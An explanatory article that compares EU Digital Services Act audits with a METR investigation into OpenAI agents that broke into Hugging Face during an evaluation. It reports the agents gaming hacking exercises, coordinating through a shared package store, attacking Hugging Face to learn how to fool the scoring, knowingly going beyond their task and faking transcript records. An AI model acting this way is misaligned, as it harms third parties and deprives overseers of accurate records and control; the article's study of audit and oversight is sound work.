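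In 2025, auditors gave no negative conclusions on access to public data, and they reached no conclusion for 24 per cent of services because of the Commission's investigations. They could have tested access with the simple check that researchers used to find that many public posts were missing from TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces.

X's fine has led to a stricter kind of audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan*, X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop using contract terms to ban them from scraping. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out all of the auditor's recommendations, whereas under Article 37 it could refuse. CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* reports that the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered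 the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient.

### What the law asks of frontier AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire an auditor. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

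Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition of an incident in California's SB 53 centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation and injured nobody, so the law didn't require a report.

Some bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier developers. People disagree about whether auditing would work best with a few evaluators embedded in a company, who could see a great deal, or a larger number of outside auditors, who would be more independent but see less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed independent investigations after serious incidents. These would look for the cause in a model's training and check whether the developer's fixes address it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After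 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much narrower. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

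They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Within these limits, the investigators learned a lot. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises that required exploiting a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

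Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they believed the scoring software would also check their transcripts to see how they had got the flags, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

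The investigators faced two problems that would arise in almost any audit of AI agents. They had to find out whether they had the whole record, and they had to interpret it correctly. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. To check this larger set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the messages. The extra time also helped them correct misunderstandings. Until the third visit, they thought a recurring term in the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent.

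The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made mistakes, tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably, and was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

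METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport crash investigators get. Both have a point, because OpenAI shared far more than it had to but kept the questions that matter most for preventing another attack out of scope.

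### The two approaches compared

| | Yearly DSA audits | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The platform, which also pays | OpenAI, by agreeing to let METR in |
| What the auditor tests | Dozens of legal duties, mostly through documents, interviews and checks of controls | Seven questions about one incident, through records of what the agents did |
| What access the auditor has | A legal right to all relevant data | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
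| What the public sees | A report every year, with some passages removed | One report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | The platform must act or explain why not; the Commission can investigate and fine it | No legal duty to act on the report |

The platform auditors had much more legal power than METR, but METR learned more about how an AI system behaved. This is probably mainly because METR studied thousands of the agents' own messages, while the platform auditors spent much of their effort checking whether a company had the right procedures. An auditor with the DSA's right to data could do what METR did.

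Both approaches let the company choose who examines it. FTI lost X as a client after a critical audit, and METR worried that a harsh report would keep companies from inviting investigators. Some critics of audits propose having a regulator assign auditors, which would remove most of this pressure to be lenient.

### Are the early rounds laying a foundation?

Defenders of the DSA audits can reasonably reply that nobody had audited duties like these before, and that the first rounds create a baseline and train auditors. There is some evidence for this. According to KPMG, most platforms now have an established process for assessing risks. Their definitions of words like "timely" are public, so outsiders can criticise them and see whether they change. Later investigators can also copy METR's check for missing transcripts.

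Bad habits could become established too. Holznagel warns against letting the weak first audits set the standard for later ones, and the practice of skipping duties under investigation has already spread to X. The baseline argument would be more convincing if the Commission ended that practice and auditors began to publish the results of experiments on recommender systems. Inexperience will no longer be a good excuse if the 2027 reports still mostly describe policies and controls.

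By then, auditors will also be preparing to report on an AI developer's main product. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU and must comply by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Going by earlier designations, the first audit should cover 2027. It will concern OpenAI's duties towards ChatGPT's users in the EU, so it probably won't examine what the company's agents do in internal tests like the one in July.
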